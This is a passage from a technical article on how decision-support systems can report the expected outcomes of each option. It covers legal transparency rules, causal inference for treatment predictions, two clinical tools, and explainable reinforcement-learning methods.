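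Yudkowsky's argument therefore still holds, although the measures could narrow the search. Lindner and colleagues suggest asking the designer for feedback when the penalty is high. In an outcome report, a high score could prompt the system to name what the action would put out of reach, and a person could decide whether to include it. The report should leave out the score itself, because it is not an outcome. People should not rely on a high score alone to identify these consequences, since Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues tested the measures as penalties in simple grids, not as a way of writing reports.

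### What the law requires

European law sometimes requires organisations to tell people about consequences, but those people are often not the ones making the decision. Under Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a significant, fully automated decision has a right to meaningful information about its logic, its significance and its "envisaged consequences" for them. If a bank's model automatically rejected a decorator's loan application, the bank would have to give her this information, but the articles would give the bank's loan officer no right to it.

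In the UK, organisations still have transparency duties when a person takes part in an AI-assisted decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, advises them in its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* to consider explaining how the system's recommendation informed that person's judgement. The guidance uses the term "outcome-based explanation" for an account of the reasoning behind a particular result, not for a report of expected outcomes.

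In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the GDPR duty to explain automated decisions (case C-203/22). A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that showing how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. That is a counterfactual explanation, so a lender could satisfy this part of the duty without forecasting whether an applicant would repay.

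Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the organisation using it enough information to interpret the output, including the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system, such as a loan officer who oversees a credit model, understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

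Neither article applies yet. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

None of these rules requires a forecast for each option. A bank could probably comply with all of them and still show the loan officer a score of 49, with clear instructions for interpreting it, but without an estimate of what would happen if she lent the money.

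## Predicting what each action would cause

Once a designer has chosen which outcomes to report, the system has to estimate how likely each one is under each action. An ordinary predictive model learns from past cases what usually happens to people with certain characteristics. Its predictions can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision, because people did not choose the actions in those cases at random.

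Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same infection, half of whom received a drug (the figures are invented).

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treated patients did better among both the severe and the mild cases, but a doctor who saw only the bottom row would stop prescribing the drug. Treated patients died more often overall because doctors gave the drug mostly to severe patients, who were more likely to die with or without it. Severity is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

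Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, E[Y], is the probability of death. An *observational prediction*, E[Y | a, x], is the average outcome among people with characteristics x who happened to receive action a. An *interventional prediction*, E[Y | do(a), x], is what the average outcome would be if somebody gave action a to everyone with characteristics x. Medical papers often write the second as E[Y(a) | x]. Every row of an outcome report needs the interventional prediction.

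The raw death rates differ from the interventional ones only in how they weight the two groups. Of the treated patients, 80% were severe, so their raw rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. If doctors treated everyone, only half of the treated patients would be severe, and the rate would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If they treated nobody, it would be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. This method is called standardisation:

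E[Y | do(a)] = Σₓ E[Y | a, x] P(x),

where P(x) is the share of all patients who have characteristics x. Compared with treating nobody, treating everyone would save 75 lives per 1,000 patients, whereas the raw rates suggest that it would cost 150.

A report for a doctor treating one severe patient should give the predictions for severe patients, 40% with the drug and 50% without it, rather than either average. If severity is the only confounder, the observational and interventional predictions are the same within each severity group.

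### How ordinary models mislead

*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) collects medical examples of this mistake. One is PREDICT, a New Zealand model built from the records of more than 400,000 people, which estimates a person's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it estimates a risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. Taking her off the medication because of the lower estimate would be a mistake, since the people on medication had probably had earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model did not include.

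Fitting the model only to untreated people would not help, because the 8% would still come from the same people. Some researchers fit models only to treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had received the therapy, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such models have no data on what happens to patients who don't start the therapy.

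A designer might instead leave treatment out of the model. One model estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia so that those at low risk could stay at home. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care. The forecast was accurate for patients who got that care, but sending them home would have deprived them of it. Schulam and Saria (2017), in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*, trace such errors to the policy that chose the actions in the training data. The forecasts can also go wrong once doctors act on them and the policy changes.

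Most available AI models for autoimmune diseases of the brain and spinal cord predict how patients will do under their current care rather than comparing treatments, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*.

Adding every available variable to a model can make its estimate of an action's effect worse. A model of deaths from covid-19, based on the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, gave current smokers a lower risk than non-smokers. But the model included respiratory disease, which smoking can cause. Comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally damaged lungs hides some of the harm that smoking does. The researchers had warned against reading the result as cause and effect, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies because of that result. A model should adjust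 for the factors that influenced the choice of action and leave out those that the action changed.

### Ways to obtain interventional predictions

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to actions at random, so severity can't influence the choice. The raw death rates are then fair estimates of the interventional ones, apart from random variation. But trials often have strict entry criteria, and *From algorithms to action* notes that a single trial is generally too small for a model to account for many patient characteristics.

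Even a good model based on trials can lead to bad decisions. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* describes a model built and tested on 1,589 participants in five trials of online therapy. The model consistently ranked patients by how much they would benefit, including in samples not used to build it. But withholding the therapy from those with a low predicted benefit made outcomes worse overall, probably because many of them would still have benefited. In the infection example, mild patients benefit less from the drug than severe ones, but withholding it from 500 mild patients would lead to 25 more deaths. This is another reason for a report to give outcomes and not only a ranking.

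Without a trial, a system can make interventional predictions from ordinary records by adjusting for confounders. Two methods are standardisation and inverse probability weighting, which weights each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. Severe patients had an 80% chance of getting the drug and mild patients had a 20% chance, so each treated severe patient counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each treated mild patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. With 160 deaths among treated severe patients and 5 among treated mild patients, the weighted total is 160 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 225 deaths per 1,000, which is again 22.5%.

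Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, list the assumptions behind these methods:

- There are no unmeasured confounders.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each action, or P(a | x) > 0. This is called *overlap*.
- One patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome, and each treatment comes in only one version.
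- The recorded outcome is the outcome of the treatment that the patient actually received.

No statistical test of the data can confirm that every confounder was measured. Suppose the hospital never recorded frailty, and that 70% of severe patients die if they are frail and 30% if they aren't. If a quarter of the treated severe patients and half of the untreated ones were frail, a drug with no effect would produce exactly the 40% and 50% death rates in the table. Records from a million patients would give more precise estimates of the same misleading figures.

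*Sensitivity analysis* estimates how far hidden confounding of a given strength could shift a prediction. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) describes a system that makes no recommendation if the resulting range includes both benefit and harm. When the researchers hid a confounder from it, the system made fewer errors than one that allowed only for statistical uncertainty. In an outcome report, a sentence such as "The drug's apparent benefit could disappear if doctors tended to withhold it from frail patients" may be more useful than a wider range, because a doctor who works on the ward may well know whether they did.

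**Combining trials with records.** A designer can also take a treatment's effect from trials and build it into a model fitted to ordinary records. This works only if the treatment has the same effect in the model's patients as in the trial's. The model also needs the effect for patients with the same characteristics as the patient being assessed, rather than the trial's overall average. In the infection example, treating everyone multiplies the overall odds of death by 0.68, but for mild patients alone the figure is 0.47. A model that used 0.68 for a mild patient would forecast a 7% risk of death with the drug instead of 5%.

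*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem: when a patient returns for repeat visits, a model can count the benefit of a treatment twice. Suppose a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease is 20%, and a drug that works only by lowering blood pressure would cut it by a fifth, to 16%. He takes the drug, and his blood pressure falls from 140 to 130. At his next visit, the model lowers its estimate to 16% because of the better reading, then takes off another fifth because he is on the drug. It reports 12.8%, although nothing has changed since the first forecast except that he took the drug. One remedy is to keep using his blood pressure from before he started the drug, which assumes that it would have stayed the same without the drug.

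Sperrin and colleagues tried several such models on the records of 4 million people in the UK. A version that could handle many different treatments was less well calibrated than their simpler models. They solved this by using an ordinary predictive model for the patient's starting risk and a separate causal model for the effect of any change.

A simulator predicts outcomes from a model of how the process works, so it can forecast the results of an action that nobody has tried. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) defines a simulator as correct if, for every starting point and every sequence of actions, its outputs have the same distribution as the real outcomes would have. A simulator that meets this definition does not have to predict what will happen to one particular patient.

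Records of past cases can prove that a simulator is wrong, but proving it right requires further assumptions, such as no unmeasured confounders. Suppose a simulator of the infection predicts that 70% of patients would die if everyone took the drug. In the records of 1,000 patients, 165 of the 500 who took it died. Even if the other 500 would all have died after taking it, the total would be 665 deaths, or 66.5%, so the simulator must be wrong whatever the confounders are. A prediction of 40% would also be wrong, since the true figure is 22.5%, but the records alone can't rule it out.

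Cornish and colleagues extended this kind of limit, which comes from the econometrician Charles Manski, to sequences of actions. They used it to test Pulse, an open-source simulator of the human body, against records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Earlier checks of Pulse had compared its outputs with published medical values and expert opinion.

A simulator that learns from records rather than from physiology or physics can also learn the confounding in those records. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a model that generates possible futures for a patient. The researchers changed a few of the patients' characteristics and simulated the results, but did not simulate different treatments. They explained that simulating treatments would require robust causal modelling, and that there was no widely accepted way to evaluate such simulations.

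### When nobody has tried the action on similar cases

If the hospital had treated every severe patient, nobody could use its records to calculate what happens to severe patients without the drug. Strict rules often create such gaps. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) gives the example of a cut-off score, where everyone above it receives the treatment and nobody below it does.

The bank that refused the decorator has this problem, because it has lent to few people with scores like hers. Those few are also unusual, because an officer who overruled the model to lend to them probably knew something reassuring about them, such as a signed contract. If the 12% chance of default is based on these borrowers, it is probably too low for other people with the same score.

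Many models will produce a forecast even if they have seen no similar cases. Suppose the hospital can also offer a severely ill patient a double dose of the drug or an operation, and has operated on 30 patients with the infection, all mild cases. A model might extrapolate from those 30 and forecast a 4% risk of death, which would make the operation look like by far the best option. The report should look like this instead.

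| Option | Severe patients who had it | Forecast risk of death | 95% range, if there are no unmeasured confounders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 400 | 40% | 35% to 45% |
| No drug | 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Double dose | 4, of whom 2 died | Too few cases for a forecast | 7% to 93% |
| Operation | None | No estimate: all 30 patients who had it were mild cases | None |

The operation stays in the table because it may still be the best choice, and the doctor can ask a surgeon or look for a trial from another hospital. Gutman and colleagues allow their system to defer, giving no recommendation for a patient. An outcome report can leave out only the forecast for one option and still give forecasts for the others.

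Designers often check overlap by estimating the *propensity score*, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives a treatment. A score near 0 or 1 suggests that few similar patients received one of the options. But *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) points out that the score alone doesn't reflect how much data there is on similar people. If the oldest patient in the records is 80, a model might still give a 95-year-old a score of 50%, which doesn't signal a problem even though the records include no one similar.

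The report can also state in advance which patients it covers. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) describes how to produce readable rules that define this group. A rule such as "adults under 80 with normal kidney function" would let a doctor see at once whether the forecasts apply to her patient.

### A tool for choosing Crohn's disease drugs

Doctors can treat Crohn's disease, a long-term inflammation of the gut, with several classes of drug, but few trials have compared the drugs with one another. In *From trial data to personalized medicine*, Rudrapatna, Ravindranath and colleagues (2025) used data on 5,703 participants in 15 trials to build a prototype that predicts how a patient would respond to each of three classes: anti-TNFs, anti-integrins and anti-IL-12/23s.

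The system predicts how far a patient's disease activity score will fall after six weeks, and doctors count a fall of 100 points as a response. The researchers first fitted a model to the 1,621 participants who had received a placebo. They used it to predict how much each of the other 4,082 would have improved on a placebo, and subtracted that from each person's actual improvement. They then fitted a separate model to the remainder for each of the three drug classes. A user enters facts such as age, weight relative to height, and earlier treatment, and sees the predicted improvement for each class.

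For 55% of the participants, the models predicted no clear difference between the drug classes. An anti-TNF was best or joint best for 42%. In a group of 139 people, mostly women over 50, the models predicted that half would respond to an anti-IL-12/23 but only 3% to an anti-TNF.

Randomisation makes the comparison of each drug with a placebo reliable, but not the comparison between drugs, because the trials had different kinds of participants. For example, 16% of participants in the anti-TNF trials had taken an anti-TNF before, compared with 74% in the anti-IL-12/23 trials. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics respond to a placebo in the same way in every trial.

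Rudrapatna and colleagues checked the results by repeating the analysis ten times, holding back a different tenth of the data each time. They found the group that did best on an anti-IL-12/23 in every round. They also tried a more flexible type of model, which reproduced 92% of the original group assignments. In earlier work, the same method had correctly predicted the result of a trial that compared two of the drugs directly.

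Predictions for individuals are much less certain. The typical error in predicting a person's response to a placebo was about 93 points, while the better classes of drug beat the others by only 30 to 40 points on average. A report that showed only the average improvement would make a doctor too confident about what will happen to her patient.

The researchers warn against using the tool for patients who would not have qualified for the trials. They also warn against using it to decide whether to add a drug that suppresses the immune system, because only 169 people in the trials had been randomly assigned to such a combination. Many others were already taking one of these drugs when they joined, for reasons the trials did not record. The tool asks whether the patient takes one, so a user could easily change that answer to "yes" and make the same mistake as with the New Zealand model by reading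 the new result as a forecast for adding the drug.

The tool also tells users who don't know the answer to a yes-or-no question to enter "No", so it treats an unknown answer as a definite "No". It predicts only how well the drugs work, and only for the first six weeks of treatment. For the 55% with no clear preference, Rudrapatna and colleagues suggest choosing by safety, tolerability and cost, none of which the tool predicts.

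### A tool for planning surgery on children's legs

Clinical gait analysis uses cameras and sensors to measure how a person walks. Experts at Gillette Children's, a hospital in Minnesota, use it to plan surgery, mostly for children with cerebral palsy. *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)* (Schwartz and Georgiadis, 2025) describes a system that gives these experts two separate kinds of prediction, based on 7,546 assessments of 2,090 people.

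The *treatment recommendation models* estimate the probability that the hospital's surgeons would have performed each of 12 operations on a particular leg. Schwartz and Georgiadis describe this probability, a propensity score, as an answer to the question "What would Gillette do?" The *treatment outcome models* predict changes in about 20 measures, such as the ankle's range of movement, with and without surgery.

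An 80% from a recommendation model therefore means that surgeons usually operated on legs like this one, not that surgery has an 80% chance of success. A family could easily confuse the two if a screen showed a single "recommended" score, so other designers should also keep the recommendation separate from the forecasts. The recommendation also helps check the forecasts, because if surgeons almost always operated on such legs, the system has little data on similar legs without surgery, and its forecast for leaving the leg alone is less reliable.

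Schwartz and Georgiadis fitted the models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. The recommendation models identified legs that had surgery about as well as legs that didn't, with an average accuracy across the two groups of 73% to 90%, depending on the operation. The outcome models gave each forecast a range meant to contain the actual result 90% of the time. For the ten measures reported, 88% to 91% of the actual results fell within these ranges. The test could check forecasts only for the treatment each leg actually had.

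The ranges were reliable but wide, "sometimes even comically so", as Schwartz and Georgiadis write. The 90% range for an overall score of walking quality was about 25 points across, while clinicians counted an improvement of at least 7.5 points as a good result. Many families will therefore read in their report that the operation could help a lot or make things worse.

Schwartz and Georgiadis also simulated what would happen if surgeons rotated the thigh bone only when the recommendation model gave a probability above 50% and the outcome model predicted an improvement of more than 7.5 points. The share of legs operated on fell from 26% to 15%, and the average predicted improvement after surgery rose from 6 points to 12. This is weaker evidence than a measured improvement would be, because a rule that selects legs with a high predicted improvement is bound to produce a high average prediction.

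Confounding could also affect the forecasts. Schwartz and Georgiadis mention that surgeons consider a patient's perceived ability to take part in rehabilitation, which the models don't capture. If surgeons operate more often on children who are likely to complete their exercises, surgery will look more effective than it is. The models also record only whether an operation took place, not details such as how far the surgeon rotated the bone, so they group many versions of each treatment together. All the data came from one hospital, and other hospitals may select patients and operate differently.

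Neither paper reports whether patients do better when doctors use the tool. Rudrapatna and colleagues say a prospective test is forthcoming, and Gillette had used its reports alongside its usual method for about a year. *Personalised management of community-acquired pneumonia* (Hatton, Atkin and colleagues, 2026) warns against confusing accurate prediction with clinical effectiveness. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which some hospitals use the model and others decide as before.

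## Making a reinforcement-learning agent state the outcomes it expects

A reinforcement-learning agent makes a long series of decisions, whereas a tool for planning surgery predicts what follows a single decision. The consequences of the agent's first move depend on its later moves, so a report on the first move has to predict the agent's own behaviour as well as the world's response.

An agent's Q-values reflect the outcomes it expects but don't show what those outcomes are. To find out, researchers either predict what the trained agent will do or change the training so that the agent learns about outcomes as well as rewards.

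### Simulating the agent's policy and the user's alternative

The method of van der Waa and colleagues starts from a user's question, such as why the agent goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall. It needs a trained agent, a world model and a list of concepts that people understand.

The system first turns the user's alternative into a foil policy that it can simulate. It adds a bonus to the agent's own Q-values:

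Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a),

where Q_t holds the values the agent learned, Q_I favours the actions the user asked about, and the foil policy chooses its actions from the total, Q_f. If a user of the six-tile grid with the slippery tile asks "Why not go Right?", a bonus of 0.2 raises Right from 4.40 to 4.60, just above Up at 4.58.

The system learns Q_I in simulation, by rewarding the actions in the user's question. The reward is proportional to exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ is a setting, so it falls to 37% of its full size at a distance of σ and to almost nothing at 3σ. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. A small σ suits a user who wants to overrule one move and hand back control, while a large one is better for considering a different strategy.

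As printed, the formula for this reward multiplies the difference between the immediate rewards of the user's action and the agent's action. If both actions lose one point, the difference is zero and the foil policy repeats the agent's choice. A builder should probably use the difference in Q-values instead, and check that the foil policy takes the action the user asked about.

The system then simulates both policies from the current state, which produces two lists of coordinates and rewards that it has to translate into terms people can understand. Van der Waa and colleagues propose training a yes-or-no classifier for each concept, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". Separate functions predict outcomes, such as reaching the goal or ending in a trap, and the designer marks each outcome as good or bad. The agent still learns from the original states and rewards, so the translation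 doesn't affect its behaviour.

The translation can introduce its own errors. If the classifier for "next to the monster" wrongly detects a monster in 5% of states, and the errors are independent, about 64% of 20-step simulations will contain at least one false alarm. The report also can't mention anything the classifiers weren't trained to detect.

Finally, the system compares the two translated lists. It can report the consequences unique to the agent's policy, or those unique to either policy. In the six-tile grid, the most probable path reaches the goal under both policies, so the comparison omits the goal and shows the user only that the direct route crosses a slippery tile. An outcome report should compare probabilities, because simulating every path would add the trap to the list but still not show that the goal is certain on one route and only 80% likely on the other.

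Reporting only how a policy differs from a known one may not save the reader any effort, because the reader also has to keep the known policy in mind. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared explanations of this kind with explanations that described the whole policy. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger.

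Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about the kinds of explanation their method can generate. Participants saw pairs of examples about the grid with the monster, chose the one that better helped them understand the agent's behaviour, and then picked the properties that had guided their choice. They preferred explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of a single action, and plenty of information to little. The researchers point out that the best single action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. Participants only gave their preferences and didn't have to predict the agent's next move or decide whether to let it continue, so the result doesn't show that longer explanations lead to better decisions.

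The main weakness of simulation is the world model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* points out that the model's small errors accumulate over a long simulation. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 74% chance of getting 30 steps in a row right. Van der Waa and colleagues left tests on complex problems to future work, where they expected the computation needed to simulate several policies to matter.

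### Splitting the Q-value by type of reward

A designer usually builds the reward from several parts, such as a bonus for arriving and a penalty for using fuel, but most agents receive only the total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent each part separately. The agent learns a Q-value for each part and chooses the action whose Q-values have the highest sum. The method needs no world model, but the designer has to set it up before training.

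The six-tile grid has three types of reward, and at a discount factor of 0.9 they divide the Q-values like this.

| Type of reward | Up | Right | Advantage of Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 7.29 | 7.20 | +0.09 |
| Ending in the trap | 0 | −2.00 | +2.00 |
| Other moves | −2.71 | −0.80 | −1.91 |
| Q-value | 4.58 | 4.40 | +0.18 |

The two totals are close because two large differences almost cancel out. A reader who thinks the designer set the penalty for the trap too low can now see how much the comparison depends on that penalty.

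With ten or more types of reward, the last column would be too long to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes each of those advantages necessary. In the grid, avoiding the trap (2.00) outweighs the extra moves (1.91) by itself, so the explanation is that Up avoids the trap but takes a longer route.

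The separate Q-values are only useful if they all describe the same future. After a move from state s to state s′, the method first finds the action a⁺ that has the highest total in s′. It then adjusts the Q-value for each reward type c towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺).

An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), calculated the value of each reward type as if the agent's next action would be the best one for that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested both methods on a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. In the tile directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the run ended. HRA had calculated the treasure value as if the agent would collect the treasure, and the gold value as if it would also go back for the gold. No single route could deliver both, because taking the treasure ended the run. An outcome report with the same fault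 would predict benefits that cannot occur together.

A third method learns the values of the policy the agent follows during training, which includes random exploratory moves. Its forecasts therefore include accidents that the agent will no longer have when it stops exploring. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that their own method converges to the correct value for each type of reward, provided the agent stores its values in a table and tries every action in every state often enough.

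In Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a rocket by firing its engines, the separate values revealed a problem with the rewards. Designers often add *shaping rewards*, small rewards for progress that make learning faster. The agent landed safely, but even near the landing pad its choices depended almost entirely on the shaping rewards for speed and distance rather than on the penalty for a crash. The separate values also showed that HRA had learned large positive values for penalties, which can never be positive. The researchers traced this fault to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network. Every builder can check the sign of each value with almost no effort.

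However, a value of −2.00 for the trap still doesn't show how likely the agent is to fall in, or when. With a penalty of 10, it could mean a 20% chance of falling in on this move or about a 30% chance of falling in four moves later.

### Making the agent choose by its predictions

Rewards are also chosen by the designer, and a decision-maker may care about something that earns none. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) let the designer name any measurable feature, such as fuel used, time spent in an area or a safe landing. The agent learns a *generalised value function* for each feature, which works like a Q-value but adds up the feature instead of the reward.

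The agent then calculates its Q-value from these predictions alone:

Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a)),

where F₁ to Fₙ are the predicted totals and C is a learned function that combines them. The agent has no other information with which to rank its actions, so its predictions are the actual basis for its choice. Lin and colleagues contrast this with simulation, which may describe a future that played no part in the agent's choice.

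The predictions and the policy depend on each other, and the system updates both from the same batch of recorded moves. It adjusts C to predict rewards and each F to predict its feature, taking the targets from an older copy of the networks that it refreshes at intervals. Lin and colleagues proved that a version that uses tables converges if the features carry enough information and the refreshes are far enough apart, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

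If C is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times the difference between the two actions. For other functions, Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*. They move gradually from the predictions for the rejected action b to those for the chosen action a, and average the effect of a small change in each feature along the way:

θᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C(F(b) + t(F(a) − F(b))) / ∂Fᵢ dt.

The contributions θᵢ × (Fᵢ(a) − Fᵢ(b)) then add up to the exact difference between the two Q-values. The system can shorten the list of contributions the way Juozapaitis and colleagues do.

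Over ten training runs each, the agents learned as well as standard agents in Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers built inside StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won almost every game against its training opponent. By the end of training, the agents' predictions were close to the results of simulated play in all three games.

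In one decision in Tug of War, the agent chose to build defenders in the top lane. It predicted that one type of enemy unit would do almost no damage to its top base, compared with 80% damage if it built in the bottom lane instead. A person can understand that reason and disagree with it without knowing anything about the agent's network.

The agent also lost a game to an opponent it had never trained against. The enemy was attacking the bottom lane, and the agent bought only one building there, although it had enough resources to defend the lane. It correctly predicted that a larger purchase would defend the lane better, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane later. These predictions were the true reasons for its mistaken choice. Lin and colleagues suspect that the agent had never lost to such an attack in training.

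They found a similar gap in Cart Pole by reversing a situation. When the cart was near the right edge, the agent pushed it left, and the explanation gave the edge as the main reason. When the cart was near the left edge, the agent again pushed it left, this time off the track, and the explanation was about keeping the pole upright. Testing mirror images of the same decision is an easy way to look for gaps in what an agent has learned.

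The designer still has to choose the features. Lin and colleagues suggest starting with the variables that define the reward and with the different ways a run can end. A single feature equal to the reward would work well for training, but it wouldn't explain the agent's choices.

### Recording the states the agent expects to visit

Yau and colleagues avoid choosing features in advance by recording expected visits to every state. They did this because several equally good policies can share the same Q-values, which then don't reveal the route. For each state and action, their belief map H holds the discounted number of times that the agent expects to make each later move. The agent updates the map whenever it updates its Q-value:

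H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) marks the move the agent has just made, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the usual Q-value update, with a count of visits in place of the reward.

When the agent in the six-tile grid has finished learning, its belief map for going Up from the start has four entries. Multiplying each entry by the reward for its move and adding the results reproduces the Q-value.

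| Tile and move | Expected visits, discounted | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, Up | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Upper left, Right | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Upper middle, Right | 0.81 | −1 | −0.81 |
| Upper right, Down | 0.729 | 10 | 7.29 |
| Total | | | 4.58 |

The consistency check multiplies the map by the rewards and compares the result with the Q-value. If the two differ, the map doesn't describe the future behind that Q-value. The check requires a fixed reward for every move. Going Right from the start can lead either to the goal side or to the trap, so the designer would have to treat the trap as an extra state with its own reward. Yau and colleagues did this in blackjack by adding states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

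Yau and colleagues proved that the check holds throughout training if the map and the Q-values both start at zero. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent's first move from the upper right tile to the goal raises the map entry from 0 to 0.5 and the Q-value from 0 to 5. The check holds because 0.5 times the reward of 10 is 5. Every later update changes both in the same proportions, so they stay consistent.

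The proof fails for deep networks because they start with random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree before the first update. Two separate networks also generalise differently from the same experience. Yau and colleagues found that the maps of deep networks still gave useful insight, but warned that they could lead someone to attribute the wrong intention to an agent and "fix" behaviour that was fine. A builder who uses deep networks should run the consistency check on real decisions and not show any belief map that fails it.

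In one blackjack test, an agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of games stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map showed that it did this because it overestimated its chance of going bust. A simulation would have shown only the actual results of its play.

The two kinds of prediction also differed in Cart Pole. Nothing in that game is random, so repeating a simulation from the same position always gave the same result. The agent's belief map was much more spread out because the agent received only rough categories of position and speed, and positions in the same category can lead to very different futures.

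The size of the belief map limits the method. Yau and colleagues divided Cart Pole into 162 states with two actions each, giving 324 state-action combinations. For each combination, a full belief map records the expected visits to all 324, so this very simple game needs about 105,000 numbers. Yau and colleagues suggest recording visits to concepts instead of states, though this would again require choosing the concepts. A chess program could then report that a move will lead to a pinned knight.

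### Reporting when each outcome will happen

Belief maps and reward types both leave out timing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an agent can choose between two actions.

| | Now | One step later | Two steps later | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.9² × 1.00 = 0.81 |

Actions A and B have the same Q-value, and splitting the reward by type doesn't distinguish them if both payments are the same type. A belief map would give the state where B pays out a weight of 0.81, which could also mean an 81% chance of reaching it immediately. A person who needs the money today can see that A is the better choice only from the per-step figures.

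Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, get these figures by changing the output of the agent's network. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single Q-value for each action with a predicted reward for each of the next N steps, plus one figure for all later rewards. These predictions add up to the Q-value, so the agent can choose its actions as before. The rewards are discounted, so action B's would be 0, 0 and 0.81, and dividing the last one by 0.9² gives the actual reward of 1.00.

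The network learns by comparing its predictions with those it makes one step later. For example, the reward it predicts three steps ahead should equal the discount factor times the reward it predicts two steps ahead once it reaches the next state. Towers and colleagues also tried training only the sum of the predictions, but this didn't produce the right reward for each step because many different sequences have the same sum.

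Researchers retrained existing agents for three Atari video games to state the outcomes they expected. The retrained agents that predicted 25 steps scored 399 in Breakout (up from 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (up from 1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pacman (up from 2,433). The extra training may account for the improvement, but adding the predictions clearly did little harm to the scores. Training ran about 10% slower than for ordinary agents.

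Over 40 predicted steps, the Space Invaders agent expected a reward every eight or nine steps. The first two peaks were sharp, while the later ones spread over several steps because the agent was less sure of the timing. In Seaquest, another Atari game, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The predictions differed briefly and then matched again, so waiting would only have delayed the reward. A person who saw this comparison would know the choice mattered little.

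For long tasks, the network can predict the total for each group of steps, such as five steps at a time. This covers a longer period with the same number of outputs but gives less precise timing.

### Predicting events step by step

The agents of Towers and colleagues predict rewards, and only in special cases do these translate into probabilities. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* predicts any outcome that the designer can define. The *expected future outcome* h steps after an action is

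O_h(s, a) = E[o_h | s, a, π],

where o_h is the value of the outcome at that step and π is the policy the agent follows after the first action. If o_h is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, O_h is the probability of the event at that step. This is much closer to an entry in an outcome report than a Q-value is.

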